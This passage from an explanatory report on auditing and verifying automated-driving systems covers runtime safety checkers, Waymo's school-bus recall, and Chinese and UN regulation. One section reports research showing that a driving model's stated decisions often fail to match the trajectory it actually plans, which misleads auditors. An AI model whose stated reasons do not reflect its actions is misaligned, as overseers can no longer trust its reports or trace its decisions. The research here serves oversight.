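A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and an instruction, and outputs a planned path and speed along with a decision in words, such as "slow down". The network can produce the words and the trajectory almost independently, so the stated decision may not explain the trajectory. An auditor therefore can't treat it like the rule that fired in the Waterloo engine, which determined the manoeuvre.

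Zhang, Shum and Breckon (2026), in *Commit2Drive*, measured how often a driving system's stated decision disagrees with the trajectory it plans. They classify each planned trajectory with a fixed rule and compare the result with the stated decision. A trajectory counts as "stop" if the final speed is below 0.5 metres per second, as "slow" or "accelerate" if the speed changes by more than 1 metre per second, and otherwise as "keep speed". On two example routes, the decision and trajectory disagreed in 94% and 44% of frames for an existing system, MindDrive, and in 6% and 5% for their own system, Commit2Drive.

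In one drive, MindDrive's output described maintaining a slow or moderate speed while its plan accelerated, and the car hit a pedestrian. An investigator who trusted the description would look for a fault in the brakes or the controller, although the fault was in the plan. It is more common for the description to be wrong when the plan is right. In a test on recorded drives that used an expert's driving as the correct answer, the description was wrong in 71% of the disagreements and the trajectory in 13%. An auditor who read only the descriptions would therefore report many bad decisions that were not in the plans.

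Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the stated decision affects the motion at all, by replacing it with another. MindDrive's trajectory matched the new decision in only 27% to 30% of frames. Its seven candidate trajectories were usually so alike that choosing between them made little difference. Commit2Drive's trajectory matched it in at least 99% of frames. It was trained to produce a suitable trajectory for each permitted decision in a scene, including those the expert driver had not taken.

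This makes it possible to plug hand-written rules into the network. The researchers added one rule to stop or slow the car at a red light and another to stop it when a collision is imminent. When a rule fires, its decision replaces the language model's. In one run, 7,375 of 26,209 decisions came from the rules, and the planned trajectory followed 7,372 of them. For those steps, an auditor can trace the plan to a named rule and the facts that triggered it.

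The three exceptions show that the network has learned to follow decisions but isn't guaranteed to. The fixed classification rule could be used at runtime to reject any trajectory that doesn't match the stated decision. The car's actual motion over the next few seconds differed from Commit2Drive's stated decision in 52.4% of frames, because the car keeps replanning. An investigator therefore can't determine from a single log entry what the car went on to do.

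Following the two rules faithfully did not improve the car's driving score, which was 53.09 without them and 51.57 with them on ten test routes. The difference may be due to chance, since MindDrive's score varies by about a point between runs even on 220 routes. The experiment tested whether the network obeys rules, not whether these two rules are good.

### What a checker can prove

Mosaic's check assumes that nobody else changes speed. Suppose the car is driving at 20 metres per second, ten metres behind a vehicle at the same speed. The forecast keeps the gap at ten metres, so the trajectory passes, whereas Responsibility-Sensitive Safety required 40.4 metres in the earlier example. If the vehicle ahead now brakes at 8 m/s², the check first predicts a collision about 0.55 seconds later. Braking equally hard is then too late, because the delay adds 11 metres to the distance the car needs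 to stop, and the gap was only ten. Le Large and colleagues deliberately kept their check simple and suggest a stricter one for real cars.

Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025), in *SANDRA*, describe a stricter check from the Technical University of Munich, applied to decisions from a language model:

1. Software describes the scene in words, and the language model returns three actions in order of preference, such as "accelerate and move to the right lane".
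2. The software turns each action into a formula in temporal logic and can add formal versions of traffic rules.
3. Reachability analysis calculates, one time step after another, all the positions and speeds that the car could have while it carries out the action and avoids other road users.
4. If this set becomes empty, the checker rejects the action and tries the next one.
5. If all three actions fail, the car follows a fail-safe plan.

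Like Becker's loose model of movement, the calculation includes slightly more than a real car can do, so an empty set proves the action is impossible under the assumptions made about other traffic. If the set isn't empty, a trajectory planner still has to find a drivable path inside it.

In the main example, the car is approaching a junction at 7.7 metres per second, and the user has asked it to drive faster. The language model, GPT-4o, first suggests accelerating into the right lane. This fails the check because a vehicle is in the way, which makes the set empty 2.4 seconds ahead. Moving right at the current speed also fails, but slowing down in the current lane passes.

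That result changes when the researchers add three German traffic rules. The car is already going too fast to restore a safe distance without braking abruptly, which one of the rules forbids unless there is a reason. No suggested action satisfies all the rules, so the car carries out the fail-safe stop. The researchers avoid a deadlock by counting such a stop as a valid reason in the formal braking rule.

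On 800 recorded urban scenes, at least one of the three suggestions was safe in 99.8% of cases on average. The figure would be lower on the road, because the checker used the other vehicles' recorded movements, which a real car can't know in advance. The test also left out the traffic rules because many of the recorded human drivers broke them.

The checker can give stronger guarantees if it considers every movement that other road users could make within assumed limits. It then has to reject more of the car's options, because the region those road users might occupy grows with each step and soon fills much of the road. In simulator tests, Lin and colleagues looked three seconds ahead when considering the most likely movements but only 1.6 seconds when considering all possible ones.

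A checker can also repair a trajectory instead of rejecting it. In *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Xing and colleagues (2024) look for the last moment at which the car could leave its planned trajectory and still obey the rules. They keep the plan up to that moment and replace the rest, using an SMT solver to determine how to satisfy the broken rule. If no such moment exists, the plan cannot be repaired and the car needs a fallback. In a test with a real vehicle, the method turned a plan that broke the stop-line rule into one that stopped before the line for the required time.

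### When no proposal passes

Mosaic's emergency stop does not have to pass the collision check. This avoids an endless search for an acceptable action, but the car may carry out a manoeuvre that the checker would have rejected. Hard braking can cause a rear-end collision, as in the toy rule base. Stopping in a straight line can also take the car away from the centre of its lane on a bend. From 20 m/s, braking at 8 m/s² takes 25 metres, which on a bend with a radius of 200 metres would leave the car about 1.6 metres off centre.

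The Munich checker prepares its fail-safe plan in advance, and the argument for its safety works by induction. Suppose the car has a verified plan for reaching a state in which it can stay safely, such as a standstill in a suitable place. The car takes a new action only if it will still have such a plan afterwards. Otherwise, it follows the plan it already has. It therefore always has a safe option, provided that it starts with a safe plan and that other road users stay within the assumed limits.

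Even a perfect fallback can make a car useless if it takes over too often. For example, a checker that rejects every trajectory except staying parked would prevent nearly all collisions the car could cause. Developers therefore need to report how often the fallback takes over as well as how many collisions remain. In Mosaic, both planners failed the check in 197 of 166,806 time steps, or 0.12%.

PDM-Closed failed in 0.45% of steps and FlowDrive* in 0.37%. If their failures were unrelated, they would have failed together in about three steps, but they did so in 197. Both planners face the same difficult scenes, such as a vehicle turning across the car's path, so their failures aren't independent even though their designs are very different. The second planner is still useful, because in more than four fifths of the steps in which one planner failed, the other had an acceptable trajectory.

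### Shared mistakes about the surroundings

The checker and the planner usually get their list of road users from the same perception software. If that software misses a cyclist, the planner proposes a path through the cyclist's position and the checker finds nothing in the way. In the San Francisco incident, the Cruise car's software had placed the pedestrian at the side of the car, so a collision check that used this estimate would probably have approved the pull-over.

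Le Large and colleagues examined the 16 collisions that remained with Mosaic's check. The logic for choosing between planners caused none of them. Five involved ghost or unstable detections in the benchmark's recordings, and four came from noisy perception or from the assumption that other road users keep their speed. Five more happened in scenarios that began in or just before an unavoidable collision, and in the last two the other road user was actually at fault.

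A separate checker therefore protects against bad planning much better than against bad information. To protect against both, it needs its own source of information, such as the second sensing system that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed. Waymo calls its validation layer independent, but its description doesn't specify whether the layer has its own perception.

### Repairing Waymo's response to school buses

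In Texas, a driver who meets a stopped school bus with its stop signals on must stop and remain stopped. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to do so, and the Austin school district documented 19 incidents. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's own explanation. Some cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The behaviour described there amounts to two rules, although Waymo has not published how the software represents it:

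- B1: IF a stopped school bus has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out THEN remain stopped.
- B2: IF the car may be holding up a priority vehicle THEN move on.

School buses count as priority vehicles, so both rules can apply to the same bus. The feature behind B2 predates the problem, which began with a software release on 20 August 2025 that changed how the car predicts the intentions of other road users. After the change, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and B2 took precedence.

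A conflict check could have found this earlier, because the two conditions can be true at the same time. Road tests of the older software would have missed it, because B2 didn't fire in these encounters. Rechecking only the changed rules wouldn't have helped either, because the update changed the predictions but neither rule.

Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October and changed the priority so that avoiding an obstruction no longer outweighs staying stopped for a bus. The company installed the update on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions. The report doesn't mention the validation layer, so it is unclear whether the layer was already in use and these trajectories passed its checks.

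NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US accident investigation agency, describes a later violation in Austin on 12 January 2026. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

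Changing the priority of B1 and B2 could not have prevented this, because the wrong answer meant that B1 no longer applied. A runtime check that accepted the assistant's answer as fact would have approved the trajectory too. A more cautious rule would keep the car stopped if its own cameras still detected an extended stop arm, whatever the assistant answered.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. The repair was therefore incomplete, but it may still have reduced the rate of incidents. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the update was complete, while almost a year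 passed between the update and the inquiry. If there had been ten incidents in those two months and 20 in the following twelve, most would have come after the update even though the monthly rate had fallen by two thirds. Outsiders can't calculate the actual change without the incident counts and the number of buses the cars met.

Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Citations are an incomplete measure of incidents, since the first known incident under the faulty release, on 22 September 2025, did not lead to a citation.

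For two other faults, Waymo temporarily narrowed the ODD while it worked on the software. After finding that its cars might drive into standing water on faster roads, it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, according to an NHTSA recall notice. It also limited freeway driving because its cars might enter closed construction zones, according to another NHTSA notice. Such a limit reduces service, but it is easier to verify than a change in behaviour, because engineers only have to show that the cars stay off certain roads or stop operating in certain weather. Authorities in Texas had asked for a similar limit around schools, but Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo declined to suspend service there because it believed its recent software fixes were sufficient.

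## What regulators ask developers to prove

US regulators investigated Waymo's cars only after they had driven past stopped school buses. China and the countries that apply the UN's new regulation will require safety evidence before a car model goes on sale. Their requirements concern how the car behaves and how its manufacturer manages risk, so a rule base, a learned policy or a mixture of the two can in principle meet them.

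### China's mandatory standard

GB 44721-2026 is China's first mandatory standard for self-driving cars. From 1 July 2027, it applies to passenger and goods vehicles at Level 3, where a person must be ready to take over, and at Level 4, but it doesn't cover automated parking (Internet Info Agency, *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems*, 2026). According to an earlier Internet Info Agency report (2026) on the June draft, models that already have approval get until 1 August 2028 to comply.

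The system must be at least as safe as a competent and attentive human driver and not create unreasonable risks for anyone on the road. This standard is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. It is also harder to measure, since crash statistics rarely separate attentive drivers from the rest.

The standard sets requirements for driving in various scenarios and for the minimum-risk manoeuvre, such as a safe stop when the system can't continue. It also covers how the system switches on and off and what the manufacturer tells users. A Level 3 system must monitor whether the driver can take over. IGARR's *China* (2026), a summary of the draft's structure, lists separate annexes for Level 3 driving on expressways and for Level 4.

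Under the June draft, a Level 4 system must manage risks without relying on remote help to perform the driving task. Waymo's confirmation requests would be a borderline case because the car waits for the remote assistant's answer before moving, although the assistant doesn't steer. TechNode reports that the final standard also covers remote assistance.

Local rules can be more specific about this. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide to the official documents, describes Shanghai's rules for driverless test and demonstration vehicles. They require one remote safety officer per vehicle, or one per three vehicles with permission, and staff must set out within 15 minutes to reach a stuck vehicle. Under these rules, the 800 cars in the earlier invented example would need at least 267 remote staff instead of ten. The queue would not have formed, but employing that many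 people would remove much of the saving from having no drivers.

Compliance with the national standard has three parts:

1. Inspectors check how the company manages safety during development, production and use.
2. They examine a safety file for the vehicle.
3. An outside testing organisation runs confirmatory tests on a track, on public roads and in simulation.

### What the safety file contains

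*自动驾驶首部强标落地* (葛 and 肖, 2026) describes the consultation draft's 17-page annex on the safety file. The manufacturer has to explain what the system does and when it can be active, and outline its hardware and software components. The file also lists the risks the manufacturer has identified, how it reduced each one or why it accepts it, and the criteria it used for testing.

The June draft asks for a safety case in the form claim, argument and evidence. The braking rule from the introduction could supply part of one:

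- Claim: the car never runs over a stop line where it has to halt.
- Argument: it begins to brake while it still has enough room to stop.
- Evidence: the proof of the braking rule, measurements of the brakes on wet and dry roads, and tests of how accurately the car measures its distance to the line.

Developers of a learned policy could support the same claim by testing it on many approaches to stop lines, or by adding a runtime check that enforces the braking rule. The proof makes the argument stronger, but both kinds of system need the evidence about brakes and perception.

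An outline of software components tells an inspector much less than a list of rules would. The inspector might learn that a car has one component for yielding to priority vehicles and another for school buses, but not which takes precedence when both apply. The fault in Waymo's system was in that order of precedence. The inspector could ask about the order, but would first have to suspect that the two components might conflict.

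The ministry's announcement sets the same requirements for hand-written rules and learned policies. On 10 November 2026, China's automotive standards committee published separate drafts of non-binding guidance specific to learned systems. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* explains that these drafts cover topics such as developing end-to-end models and testing systems built on them.

### A driving test for traffic law

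In September 2026, Chinese authorities opened consultation on a mandatory test of whether automated vehicles comply with traffic regulations. A draft revision of the country's Road Traffic Safety Law would require a vehicle model to pass such a test, run by a qualified institution, before it could be approved for production or import.

The test would examine the car's behaviour, as *TrafficSignBench* does, so testers wouldn't need access to the rules or the network. It could have detected Tesla's rolling stop the first time the car reached an empty all-way junction. It would be less likely to detect the Zenuity fault, which in the invented version appears only if the planner changes its request between two calls.

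The draft law would also make the manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic violations committed while the system is active. A company that blamed something else would have to prove it. This would give manufacturers a reason to keep records that trace a decision to its cause, which is easier with a rule engine than with a neural network. A separate mandatory standard has required automated vehicles to record driving data since January 2026, and guidance from China's Supreme People's Court lets courts demand those records when needed to establish the cause of a crash.

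### The UN regulation

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted two texts, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that both are based on a safety case combined with a safety management system. Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles under a shared UN agreement. According to a United Nations notice (2026), such a regulation takes effect on the date it specifies, except in countries that have objected or chosen not to apply it yet. The global technical regulation has no direct force, so each country has to write it into its own law.

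*UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026) describes the UN's approach as technology-neutral and performance-based. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), manufacturers must test in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and keep monitoring and reporting once the cars are in use. GlobalAutoRegs also records that Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

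According to a recital in EU law on fully automated vehicles, published by EUR-Lex, these systems are so complex that performance tests need to be supplemented with the manufacturer's own documentation. An official who watches a car stop correctly at fifty junctions still doesn't know what it will do at another. In the safety case, the manufacturer is supposed to explain why those fifty are representative, and the authority then has to judge whether the explanation is good enough.

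China helped lead the work on the UN's global text. The ministry says that, compared with the UN text, the Chinese standard has more detailed requirements for each level and a uniform set of test scenarios (北京青年报, *自动驾驶系统研发验证过程中须开展道路试验*, 2026). Uniform scenarios make manufacturers' results comparable, but they also let developers tune a car to tests they know in advance.

In November 2026, China, the United States, the EU and four other governments proposed further work on both UN texts, with final drafts due by January 2029. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the motoring federation FIA calls the rules a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology.

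### The United States

US manufacturers self-certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards. No federal agency examines how an automated car makes decisions before it goes on sale. States can require permits, which let California take Cruise's driverless cars off the road. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Sidley, presents the UN text as a framework for regulating and validating these vehicles. The text would need federal rulemaking to become binding in the United States.

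| | China | UN Regulation No. 185 | United States (federal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design evidence before sale | safety file | safety case | manufacturer's own certification |
| Audit of the company | yes | yes | none required before sale |
| Driving tests before sale | by the manufacturer and an outside organisation | simulation, track and road | left to the manufacturer |
| After sale | data recording and checks on the company | monitoring and reporting | investigations and recalls |
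| Decision logic that officials see | outline of the software, with risks and test criteria | what the safety case contains | mainly what an investigation or recall brings out |

American regulators have sometimes obtained a description of a rule that is more exact than an outline of components. Tesla's recall report, for example, listed all seven conditions for the rolling stop, but by then the rule had been in use on public roads for more than a year.

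How much outsiders can check also depends on the data they get. Shinde and colleagues describe a standard set of driving measurements with three levels of access. Black-box measurements require nothing from the car's software, grey-box measurements require the software's status, and white-box measurements require its full internal data. Someone at the roadside can see that a car has passed a school bus, but an investigator needs white-box data to find out that the car passed because its software had classified the car as blocking the bus.

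### Faults, limitations and learned components

Engineers usually build a safety case on several industry standards, each for a different source of danger. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a failed circuit or a programming error. Becker's conflict check helps to meet the standard's demand that requirements be consistent and complete. An engineer could show that a rule base is consistent by showing that no situation triggers two incompatible rules. The engineer can check the written requirements for a neural network in the same way, but still has to show separately that the network meets them.

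ISO 21448, the standard for "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers hazards that arise when nothing has malfunctioned. The Cruise crash fits this description, because the car misjudged where the pedestrian was although each part had apparently worked as designed. The standard requires developers to test known dangerous situations and to look for unknown ones.

ISO/PAS 8800 extends this work to components that use machine learning. According to Shinde and colleagues, it addresses weaknesses that the other two standards don't cover. A pedestrian detector may work as designed and still miss people in wheelchairs because its training data contained too few of them. Because the fault isn't in the code, the developers have to examine the data and test the trained network on the kinds of people and conditions it will meet. This also applies to a rule-based car's perception software.

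### Complete against which list?

To measure completeness under any of these standards, developers need a list of situations, and an ODD doesn't provide one. It might include "two-lane urban roads in daylight, up to 50 km/h", but a tester can't tell from that whether to test with a school bus, a dark traffic light or a person lying in the road.

Shinde and colleagues propose a list of 21 behaviours for automated vehicles: eight for highways, eight for cities and five for freight hubs, where trucks queue and dock. The city behaviours include obeying stop signs, yielding and turning left across oncoming traffic. Each behaviour has a trigger, conditions for starting and ending it, the objects the car must detect, ways to measure success, and the road or weather conditions that change what counts as success.

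A tester needs something more specific than a behaviour like "change lane", such as "change lane in rain at 105 km/h into a two-second gap". Shinde and colleagues produce such tests by combining each behaviour with different values for the road, signs, temporary changes, other road users, weather and digital information. Ten factors with three values each give 3^10 = 59,049 combinations per behaviour, or about 1.24 million across all 21 behaviours, without varying the exact distances and speeds.

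The list of 21 behaviours addresses only some of the faults seen in incidents on public roads. Stop-sign compliance covers Tesla's rolling stop, and the temporary road changes could cover closed construction lanes. The only entry for emergency vehicles is under highways. No entry deals with what to do after hitting someone or mentions school buses, so a developer who covered the whole list could still have released both the Cruise fault and Waymo's school-bus fault.

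Shinde and colleagues present the taxonomy as illustrative rather than complete. They leave developing a score for how much of it a test programme has covered for future work. They also cite research that found a persistent gap between the number of scenarios needed for statistical confidence and the number that anyone can compute.

France's transport ministry has tried a similar exercise. DGITM (2025), a document from its transport directorate, combines scenarios devised by experts with requirements from the highway code. Traffic law is a useful second source because it covers situations that engineers might forget, such as school buses and level crossings, but it provides little guidance on objects that have fallen onto the road.

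### Sifakis on simulated miles

*对话图灵奖得主希发基思* (肖, 2026) reports that Joseph Sifakis, who shared the 2007 Turing Award for work on model checking, thinks the robotaxi industry still has no scientific way to show that its cars are safe. Some US companies claim 10 to 11 billion simulated miles without an accident, but Sifakis considers such claims meaningless from a technical point of view.

A simulated mile has no fixed equivalent in road miles, so a company has to show how the two relate and disclose the weather, traffic and vehicle settings it used. Even ten billion simulated miles provide no evidence of how a vehicle responds to moose if the simulator doesn't include them.

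The more basic objection is that nobody has a coverage criterion for automated cars, a way to establish that the tests include every kind of dangerous situation. Conventional software has such criteria: a tester can, for instance, require every branch of a program to run at least once and use a tool to find the ones that haven't.

A tester can similarly check that every rule in a rule base has fired. The Waterloo learning algorithm comes close to guaranteeing this, since it discards any narrowed rule that fires in none of the labelled scenes. Yet 37 interventions on the test drive happened because the car met something outside its ODD. The labelled scenes had exercised the rules but had not covered everything the car met on the road. Sifakis asks for coverage of the situations that occur on the road, which readable rules only partly provide.

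Sifakis suggests that engineers verify each of a car's manoeuvres separately, of which there are about 15 kinds, and then verify the combinations. The second step is harder because 15 manoeuvres give 15 × 14 = 210 ordered pairs of different manoeuvres, and a car may enter the second manoeuvre at a speed or position that its separate proof didn't allow for. The goal-aware extension of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety offers a way to join such proofs, but engineers have to work out the linking conditions for each sequence.

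Sifakis also prefers China's approach of setting rules and testing compliance to the American reliance on companies' own statistics, even if it slows the technology down. He has a professional interest as chief scientific adviser to the AI centre of CaoCao Mobility, a Chinese ride-hailing company that plans to have 100,000 robotaxis by 2030. The Chinese standard doesn't solve the coverage problem either, because it tests every manufacturer on the same scenarios without showing that those scenarios include every danger.

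### What crash statistics can show

Developers with large fleets can argue that they don't need a list of situations, because their cars encounter situations on real roads as often as they naturally occur. If the cars crash less often per mile than human drivers on the same roads, they are safer, whatever the reason. Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver. Real mileage is much better evidence than simulated mileage, and it can be very strong evidence for common kinds of crash.

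If human drivers have one crash with a serious injury every five million miles, an equally safe fleet would have about 40 over 200 million miles. The chance that such a fleet would have ten or fewer by luck would be below one in ten million.

Fatal crashes are much rarer. The US average is about one per 100 million miles, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would average two in 200 million miles. It would still have about a 14% chance of having none, so a record without fatal crashes over that distance wouldn't prove the fleet is safer. The fleet would need to drive roughly 300 million miles without a fatal crash to bring that chance down to 5%.

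The benchmark matters as much as the mileage. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' figure of one fatal accident per million hours equals one per 30 million miles at 30 mph. At that rate, the chance of driving 200 million miles without a fatal crash is about 1 in 800. A fair comparison must also cover the same roads, weather and times of day, and allow for the minor crashes that human drivers never report. Even then, a car that is safer than the average driver may not be as safe as the attentive driver in the Chinese standard.

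The calculations also assume that the driver stayed the same over all the miles. A software update introduced Waymo's school-bus fault, so no number of earlier miles could have revealed it, and because it caused no known collisions, it would not have appeared in later crash figures either. A traffic-law test involving a school bus could have found the fault within hours, provided that it reproduced the situation in which the software determined that the car was in the bus's way.
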